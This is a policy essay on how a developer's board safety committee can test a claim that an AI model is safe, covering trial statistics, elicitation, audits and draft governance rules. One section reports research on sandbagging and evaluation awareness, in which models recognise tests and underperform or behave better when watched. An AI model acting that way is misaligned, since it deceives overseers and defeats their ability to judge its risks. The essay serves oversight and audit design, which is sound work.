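Suppose the managers of an AI developer want to release a new model, and their paper for the board's safety committee relies on one test. In 100 attempts, the model never managed to break into a simulated power company and switch off a substation. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, so management concludes that this model is below the threshold and safe to release. The committee votes in two weeks. One member has run AI evaluations, and the committee can hire an outside adviser at the company's expense. This hypothetical case uses real methods for checking the claim.

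### What 100 failures show

A model that fails 100 times in a row may still be able to succeed. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% success rate would therefore fail all 100 attempts about 37% of the time.

Statisticians summarize a clean record of n trials with a 95% upper bound, the success rate p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications.

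Management's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from its test. The threshold is 1%, but 100 clean trials are compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it would take 299 clean trials to get the upper bound below 1%, about 3,000 for one in 1,000 and about 30,000 for one in 10,000.

The 3% success rate is an upper bound and the true rate could be zero, so a director would be wrong to tell her colleagues to expect 3%. But she can ask what would happen if the rate were that high. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Only a tiny share of those queries would come from people attacking a power company, so the table assumes 10,000 attempts. It multiplies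 attempts by the success rate to get the expected number of successes, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for safety failures in general.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts, at that rate | Chance that one attacker succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 | 78% |
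| 300 | 1% | About 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 3 | 1.5% |

How many trials are enough depends on how bad a success would be, which is for the directors to judge more than the testers. Kaur shows how to turn their judgment into a number of trials. Say the board thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that this model is as likely to be dangerous as not. The test then has to shift those odds by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model succeeds 1% of the time and an acceptable one succeeds half as often, 915 trials without a success would be enough. If the dangerous rate is one in 10,000, it would take about 92,000.

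Testing becomes impractical for still rarer events. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials wouldn't halve the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

### What the director can find in the papers

The formula assumes 100 independent trials, so the expert director should first ask what the testers counted as a trial. They may have written ten prompts and run each one ten times. If repeating a prompt always gives the same result, the 100 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Repeats are usually only partly alike, but by Kaur's formula, even a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten makes 100 trials equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

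Or perhaps one expert tried 100 tricks in a row, adjusting each one to the model's last response. Kaur would count that as a single trial, because the attempts depend on each other. The upper bound after one failed trial is 95%, so the test provides almost no information. To add a second trial, another tester would have to start from the beginning.

Real disclosures can be ambiguous in this way too. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a set refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt. The number of harmful answers matters because users receive individual answers, but Kaur points out that nobody can tell from the card how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

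The director could find several other problems without touching the model:

- Weak elicitation. An appendix shows that the model had 30 minutes per attempt and no specialist hacking tools. The testers also left its safety training in place, so some of the failures were refusals.
- No positive control. The testers never ran the same test on a model that they knew could do the task. If a capable model would also have failed 100 times, the test can't detect the ability.
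- A moved threshold. Last year's policy counted an attempt as a success if the model reached the control network. The new policy requires it to switch off the substation as well. The model reached the network in 4 of its 100 attempts, and the company changed the definition a week later.
- Missing safeguard tests. Management left these out because it thinks the model lacks the ability. If that is wrong, nothing in the paper shows that the safeguards would stop an attacker.

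The new definition of success may be better, since reaching a network does less harm than cutting off power. The timing is still suspicious, as it was when Silicon Valley Bank changed its model's assumptions while over its risk limit. If the company had written down the test and its pass mark in advance, as Kaur recommends, the director could compare the two documents.

A director with no experience of evaluations might have noticed the small number of trials, but probably not the missing positive control. This is the strongest argument for an expert seat. But all of her findings depend on the appendix, the test plan and the dated versions of the policy, which a typical board paper would leave out, so she has to ask for them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and a director can reasonably do the same.

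She could also ask management to fill in Kaur's reporting template, which has 22 fields, including the unit of trial, the number of successes and the result of the positive control. Companies already have most of this information, but they rarely publish it. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

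### What needs access to the model

The committee hires an adviser and insists that he get the same access as the company's own testers. He begins with the logs, which record what happened in each attempt. In 20 of the 100 attempts, the testing software crashed before the model could do anything. That leaves 80 real trials and raises the upper bound to 3.7%. The company's testers may simply have missed the crashes, because a program that counts successes would record a crash as a failed attempt.

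Next, he repeats some of the original attempts to see whether he gets the same result, and checks that the company tested the version it plans to sell. Then he tries harder than the company did, using a version of the model without safety training, giving it proper tools and a full day per attempt, and running the positive control.

Skilled elicitation can provide far more evidence than extra trials. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence if each trial had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding against a dangerous model. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would together provide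 weaker evidence than one failure of the original campaign. The percentages are illustrative, and the rate for acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. The board needs the adviser's estimates of how often the attacks would succeed against both dangerous and acceptable models.

He could also estimate the danger from rare prompts that the test missed. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, including prompts that almost never did, and used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst results in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk from the most dangerous prompt about a third of the time, so a high forecast is a stronger reason to delay a model than a low forecast is to release it.

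The adviser makes 300 new attempts, and the model switches off the substation in three of them. Management may still have been honest, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 80 trials in a row about 45% of the time, even without his improvements to the test. But three successes that he can reproduce show that the model has the ability, which no number of failures could have ruled out. The observed rate is exactly at the company's threshold, and the upper bound is about 2.6%. Management can no longer argue that the safeguards don't need testing.

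### What neither of them can settle

Even if the adviser had also found no successes, the model might have been failing on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and a model could do it if it recognized that it was being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy institute, describes growing evidence that models already underperform in this way, and that some also behave better in tests of their conduct than they would in real use.

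Models can recognize many tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked which was which. They scored each model on how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. However, a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, or act differently if it does.

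The evidence that models act on this knowledge is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open models showed the same pattern. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, but carried out the instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which saying they were in a test had little effect on how reasoning models behaved.

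Reading logs can't settle the question either, because a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of one of Anthropic's Mythos models found it doing this and adjusting its behavior. The post also reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness when testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

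Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to see inside models. Such access would help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But the researchers knew what they had trained it to do. An adviser who examines an ordinary commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so he can reduce the board's doubt but not remove it.

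Another unknown is how closely test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur did compare two popular sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 ordinary user queries and found little resemblance, but that may not matter much, because attackers don't write like ordinary users. The simulated power company could also be much easier or much harder to break into than a real one.

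### Internal audit

The adviser has examined one test, but the crashed runs and the changed definition suggest a wider problem with how the company tests its models. Internal auditors are better placed to investigate that. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) proposed that AI developers divide risk management into three lines, as listed companies commonly do. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks, specialist risk teams support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works. The auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

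Schuett thought internal auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He also warned that senior managers can capture internal auditors, that audits slow the company down, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practice. WorldCom supports both the benefits and the concerns, since its internal auditors found the fraud, but only after it had gone on for years.

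Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what such auditors might examine:

- The model itself, including its dangerous abilities and whether the evaluations are valid. These audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.
- The systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and monitoring. At the imaginary company, auditors could find out whether the testing software also miscounted crashes in earlier evaluations.
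- The company's governance, meaning who can approve a release, change a threshold or override an objection. These audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

A governance audit would probably have caught the new definition of success before the board paper was written, because such an audit needs only dated documents and a few interviews. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks frontier developers' governance in this way, even though companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to their boards.

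The paper favors an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, which lets the company limit how many outsiders see its most sensitive information. Scheduling audits is harder because developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals, with quick reviews when something important changes.

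### Outside audit

Internal auditors still work for the company, so outsiders have less reason to believe them. Brundage and colleagues describe what an outside auditor could conclude at each of their four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests reveal |
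| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | Careless testing, selective reporting, and differences between written policy and practice |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the model's internal workings | Most deliberate concealment |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Determined, well-funded deception |

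A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so they might have repeated management's conclusion. A level 2 auditor reproduces some of the company's evaluations and confirms that the company is selling the model it tested. Level 2 is right for the substation claim, but the audit takes months and the committee votes in two weeks. The directors would need to start the audit before management brought them the model. An embedded assessor could shorten the wait.

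A board can read too much into even a good audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may be right about one model while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere, such as a version with fewer safeguards for a particular customer. A small change can also make the findings outdated within days. If the company gave the model a new hacking tool after the audit, the directors would need to know whether the auditor had tested the model with that tool.

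### When the experts disagree

The adviser recommends a delay. The company's head of testing replies that three successes in 300 attempts mean little, because few attackers would have a version of the model without safety training or a full day of computing time. Both positions are reasonable, and the other directors can't settle the argument by asking who the expert is.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often specialists disagree about safety research. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Their preferences between pairs of proposals matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, researchers outside it agreed 68% of the time.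 Agreement reached 77% only in a selected set of 92 comparisons, in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. AI models couldn't settle these disagreements, because the best one matched the researchers' choices in only 60% of the selected comparisons.

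Specialists would probably agree more often about the substation test than about research proposals, because a finished test is easier to check than a proposal is to judge. They should nearly always agree that 20 runs crashed. Whether the adviser's elicitation was realistic is more like the questions in *TASTE*, because the answer depends on a guess about what attackers will do.

The directors could borrow the study's procedure by asking the adviser and the head of testing to write down their conclusions and confidence levels separately, then discuss their differences and revise. This would at least remove the misreadings. If the two still disagreed about something important, the committee could ask a second outside specialist to score the same evidence before seeing either opinion. A single adviser's report deserves less deference than Delaware law encourages directors to give it.

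On this evidence, the committee should reject the claim that the model is safe because it can't do the task. Management could then claim that the model sometimes can, but that the company's safeguards would stop almost anyone who tried. That claim would need its own tests. If each of two safeguards fails 1% of the time, managers may multiply the rates and report a combined failure rate of one in 10,000. The directors should watch for this shortcut, because it works only if the safeguards fail independently, and the same prompt might defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that when failures may be linked in any way, testing the parts of such a system separately gains nothing over testing the whole. The adviser should therefore attack the model with both safeguards switched on, and the committee should count those attempts.

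## Drafting an AI version of the rules, and the objections

Developers mostly decide for themselves how their directors check safety claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found board-level risk committee oversight at only three developers. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on that criterion. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports on capabilities and safeguards but had no designated risk committee. Anthropic has since created its safety and risk committee.

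The median developer scored 20% on governance overall. A developer that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 75%, and this gap was the widest of the four areas in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while some methods of measuring AI risk still have to be invented. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some evaluators more freedom to publish. The scores are based on companies' written policies, so a developer with an active committee could still score badly.

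### What current laws ask of boards

California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the archived copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment and internal governance, but the company decides what that approach is. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains this arrangement, in which companies design and disclose their own practices and government bodies verify what they report.

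SB 53 does not require a board committee or any expertise among directors. Its one provision about directors concerns whistleblowers. A company must give employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An engineer who thinks her company rigged a safety evaluation probably has this right in California, at least if the company used the result to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, though she had no such right under Rule 10A-3. But a quarter is nearly as long as the typical gap between major releases, so her warning could reach the directors after the model is released.

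According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the act would have required annual outside audits, but not until 2030, to give the young AI audit industry time to grow. The final act has no audit requirement.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The original version required developers to designate senior compliance staff, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) instead requires the company to describe its governance practices in a framework much like California's, and the framework requirements don't mention directors. The final law also omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier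 drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

The European Union comes closest to a board rule in the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). A company that signs the code must assign responsibility for overseeing its most serious risks. It can satisfy this requirement by giving the job to a board committee or another suitable independent body and meeting three further conditions on management and internal assurance. The code is optional because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

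The code requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody suitable. It lists qualifications for the people who test a model, but its provisions on board oversight list none for the directors who receive the results.

### Fan and Nguyen's safety committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a much stronger rule. After studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not resolved the conflict between safety and profit. Their main evidence was the departure of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024. They want states to amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board,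 require periodic audits and consult experts inside and outside the company.

Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, support their proposal by pointing to the committees that listed companies already have. They describe the audit committee as having a financial expert among its members and cite the SEC's Item 407, but that rule only requires a company to disclose whether it has one. Their proposal for three experts therefore goes well beyond the precedent. It may still be right, but it needs its own justification.

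Its scope is also awkward. A rule for startups would miss Alphabet and Meta, and would probably no longer cover Anthropic. State corporate law binds only companies incorporated in that state, so a developer that disliked Delaware's version could reincorporate in Texas. Fan and Nguyen suggest the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of willing researchers, but the association represents the investors who fund these companies, which makes it an odd source of people to check them.

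A committee made up entirely of specialists might also lack the standing to confront a chief executive, and standing mattered in the research on financial experts. The committee would consult outsiders, but the proposal gives it no explicit budget for them and no right to get them access to a model. They could end up like WorldCom's auditors, who had the expertise but lacked the access.

### An illustrative expert rule

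The following two rules illustrate what a legislator would have to decide. No regulator or legislature has proposed them in this form.

The first would require a developer to disclose whether the committee that oversees safety includes an AI technical expert. A developer without one would have to explain why and describe its search. An expert would need all five attributes in the middle column.

| Financial expert | AI technical expert (illustrative draft) | Is there an outside standard to judge by? |
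|---|---|---|
| Understands accounting principles and financial statements | Understands how developers train and test frontier models, and what evidence a safety claim needs | No, mostly the developer's own framework |
| Can assess how the principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves | Can assess the judgments behind a claim, such as thresholds, elicitation and assumptions about attackers | Barely: the EU code asks for state-of-the-art elicitation, which keeps changing |
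| Has worked with comparable financial statements | Has designed, run, checked or tried to defeat evaluations of models near the frontier at the time, or actively supervised people who did | Not needed, since the work itself is evidence |
| Understands internal controls over financial reporting | Understands controls over testing and release, such as logs, model versions and who may change a threshold | Partly, from internal audit and computer security |
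| Understands what an audit committee does | Understands what a board safety committee does | No, few such committees exist |

The first row is the hardest to translate. An AI expert can show that the company broke its own policy, but if she thinks the policy is too lax, she can offer only her judgment. The draft can't create the missing standards, but it could require the expert to understand any recognized evaluation standards as they appear. SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

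For the third attribute, a legislator could borrow from the EU code, which gives three examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators. The first is a PhD, recognized publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk. The second is having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and the third is three years of directly relevant work. The draft would accept the second or third but not a PhD alone. A doctorate in machine learning can involve no safety testing, and the SEC had good reason to prefer experience to education.

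The computer scientist who failed the SEC's definition because she had never worked with accounts might pass this one if she had spent several years trying to break the safeguards of commercial chatbots. That work would give her the third attribute and probably the first two, and she could learn the fifth. If her laboratory had only built faster image classifiers, she would fail again, however famous she was. The former finance chief would also fail because she has never assessed an evaluation, though she understands controls better than the scientist does.

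No single director could cover every subject, because biological weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned models need different specialists. Under the EU code, a testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The draft therefore calls for someone who can judge evaluations in general, with an adviser supplying specialist knowledge such as biology.

Along with the name, the developer would have to publish:

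- the evaluation work that qualifies the expert, and the last year in which she did such work herself
- her jobs, shareholdings and research funding from any frontier developer in the past five years, and any close ties to the chief executive
- how many times the committee hired outside advisers during the year, and whether management refused any of their requests.

The draft would keep the SEC's safe harbor for the named director.

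### An illustrative adviser rule

The second rule would give the safety committee the powers that audit committees have had since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, plus the access that Rule 10A-3 leaves out:

1. The committee may hire technical advisers and lawyers of its own choice without management's approval.
2. The developer pays them an amount that the committee sets. The fee can't depend on what they find.
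3. Advisers get at least as much access as the developer's own evaluators. This includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the logs of earlier tests, enough computing power and interviews with staff. Management can't read the advisers' test runs without their permission.
4. Advisers get at least 20 business days for a new evaluation, unless the committee accepts less and records why.
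5. Advisers must protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. No confidentiality agreement may limit what they tell the committee or a regulator responsible for the developer.
6. Advisers report to the committee without managers present and list every request that management refused. Managers see the report no earlier than the committee does.
7. The developer's head of evaluations may take results straight to the committee, which must approve that person's pay and any dismissal.

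The third and fourth provisions adapt terms for evaluators that are already in the EU code. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, twice as long as the committee had in the simulated power company example, so directors would have to hire the adviser before management asked for a vote. The ban on reading test runs matters because a developer that knew the adviser's tests could train the next model to pass them.

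Confidentiality is a harder problem. Developers have good reason to control who can access an unreleased model, and the code treats deeper access as a possible security risk. A workable version of the rule would let the developer reject an adviser on security grounds, but only if it gave the committee its reasons. Otherwise management could use screening to choose the adviser indirectly.

Independence also needs a definition. The code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A single fee doesn't make a large firm dependent, but a five-person research group that earns most of its income from one developer does depend on it. Before hiring an evaluator, the committee should ask what percentage of its income comes from the developer.

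The cost is modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above California's threshold, and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

### Disclosure or mandate, and for whom

The expert rule should require developers to disclose whether they have an AI expert and, if they don't, explain why. The evidence that financial experts improve accounts is too mixed to justify forcing every developer to appoint an AI expert. A mandate would also be either too strict for some developers to meet or so vague that any developer could meet it, and Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the problem with a vague mandate.

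The adviser rule should be mandatory because it doesn't require a developer to find a rare expert for its board, and a committee that sees no need for advice doesn't have to hire anyone. If it never does, the disclosure of how often it hired advisers would let outsiders ask why.

Both rules should cover all large frontier developers, listed or not. The danger from a model doesn't depend on whether its developer is publicly traded, and OpenAI isn't yet. California's definition could serve as a starting point, since its revenue threshold exempts small companies. The rules should also apply to whichever committee oversees safety, whatever its name or place in the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit parent, so a rule about "the board of the developer" could miss it. Where no such committee exists, the independent directors could hold the powers jointly.

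California could add the expert disclosure to the topics a safety framework must cover. A developer that failed to publish it would risk SB 53's existing penalty of up to $1 million. The adviser mandate fits less easily into such a law because it changes how a company is governed, which in the United States is usually a matter for the state of incorporation. Congress could impose the mandate on all developers, but Delaware could impose it only on companies incorporated there.

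Congress might also override the state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would do so, and would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for mandatory outside audits.

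If Congress does require audits, it will have to decide who hires the auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms. Accounting firms answered to management in practice until section 301 put them under the audit committee. An audit law that let managers pick the auditor would copy the arrangement Congress abandoned in 2002.

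### Deference and crowded boards

In April 2026 the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton published *Board Oversight of AI*, a memo by Gesser, Juergens and Regner on whether boards need AI experts. It warns that other directors may defer too much to the expert, challenge management less and lose their incentive to learn about AI. Deference would be riskier with AI than with accounting because AI safety specialists often disagree, as the *TASTE* study found.

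The safe harbor is a partial reply, since it leaves the other directors' duties unchanged. Agrawal and Chadha's results also show no sign that financial experts make committees complacent. The second rule offers better protection, because an adviser gives the other directors a second opinion to compare with the expert's.

The memo's alternative is for directors to rely on managers, such as a chief technology officer, and on outside advisers. Relying on managers is sensible when a retailer's board wants to know how the company uses chatbots, but it doesn't work when the board has to check the managers' own claim. Delaware law protects directors who rely on officers in good faith, but that doesn't make the officers more reliable.

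The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, agreed with the memo and complained that commentators have, over the years, demanded directors who specialize in accounting, cybersecurity, risk management, environmental and social issues, staff and geopolitics. Board seats are limited, so each one that goes to a single-subject specialist is unavailable to someone who knows the industry and what makes the company succeed.

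This is right for most companies. The SEC heard much the same about cybersecurity before it dropped its expert item. But according to the memo, very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board. Frontier developers are surely among those few. At an AI developer, someone who understands how models work and fail has the industry knowledge that, according to the blog, should be protected. The draft covers only one seat, and only at companies whose main danger to the public is a product they sell or are spending heavily to develop.

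### Few candidates, with ties to the industry

Gesser and colleagues also point out that few people combine deep AI expertise with the other qualities of a good director, and that those who do often have investments in AI companies or business with their suppliers. The problem is worse for frontier developers, because the best-qualified people have usually worked for one, hold shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

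The numbers are small on both sides, however. Stelling and colleagues found twelve companies with published frameworks, so one expert each would require about a dozen people. Fan and Nguyen's committees would require 36. The SEC widened its definition in 2003 partly because it had to work for thousands of companies, but a rule for a dozen developers can stay narrow.

Ties are more difficult, because a strict ban could exclude nearly everyone who has tested a frontier model. The draft makes the developer publish them, and a legislator could add a cooling-off period. The Federal Reserve uses three years for the chair of a bank's risk committee. The same period here would exclude a researcher who left the developer last spring but not one who left in 2021. Recent employees of a rival would still qualify, and they are probably better placed than anyone to spot a weak evaluation. But they also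 have confidential knowledge of their old employer and may still own its shares, which the board would have to make them sell.

A developer could also claim too easily that it had looked and found nobody. Under the EU code, a signatory that can't find an outside evaluator is expected to have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The "explain" half of the draft could require evidence of a similar search.

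### Old skills and empty labels

A retired audit partner's knowledge of accruals stays useful for years, but an AI researcher who last tested a model in 2023 may never have dealt with one that works alone for a day or can detect that it is being tested. Gesser and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but it could make an expert's designation misleading within a single term on the board.

Some of the expertise lasts longer than that. The director's questions in the power company example would have been just as good ten years earlier. Elicitation is the part that goes out of date, and the adviser can supply it. The draft also requires the developer to publish the last year the expert did hands-on work, and the board to decide every year whether she still qualifies. A fixed limit, such as five years, would be simpler but would disqualify some people with excellent judgment.

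The expert label can mislead people even when the expert's skills are current. A developer could name a distinguished researcher who attends four meetings a year and reads what managers send her. Journalists and investors might then worry less about the company's safety claims, even though no one was checking those claims any better. Silicon Valley Bank's description of its directors was similarly reassuring.

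Developers can reply by publishing facts that are harder to fake than a title. A reader learns much more from "Our expert led evaluations of two frontier models between 2022 and 2025, and the committee hired no outside advisers this year" than from "our committee includes an AI technical expert". A developer would also have to disclose any adviser's request that management had refused, which no company would want to do. But these facts wouldn't show whether the expert asked good questions. The first rule might not be worth having without the figures on advisers.

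### People who own no shares

The financial expert rule protects investors, who lose money when accounts are false. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, most victims will own no shares in the developer. The disclosure might even make investors worry that a strict expert would delay profitable releases.

This is a good reason to put the rule in a safety law instead of securities law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It expressly excludes falls in share value. A disclosure under that law would go on a public website, where residents, insurers, researchers and journalists could read it, and the attorney general could sue the company if it failed to publish. The adviser rule would help outsiders more directly, because advisers could tell a regulator what they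 had told the committee.

Neither draft specifies whose interests directors must put first, so a well-advised committee could still release a dangerous model because a delay would cost too much. OpenAI's agreement with California addresses this by requiring the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. A legislature could extend that requirement to every large frontier developer, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers no precedent, because it doesn't require audit committees to put anyone ahead of shareholders.
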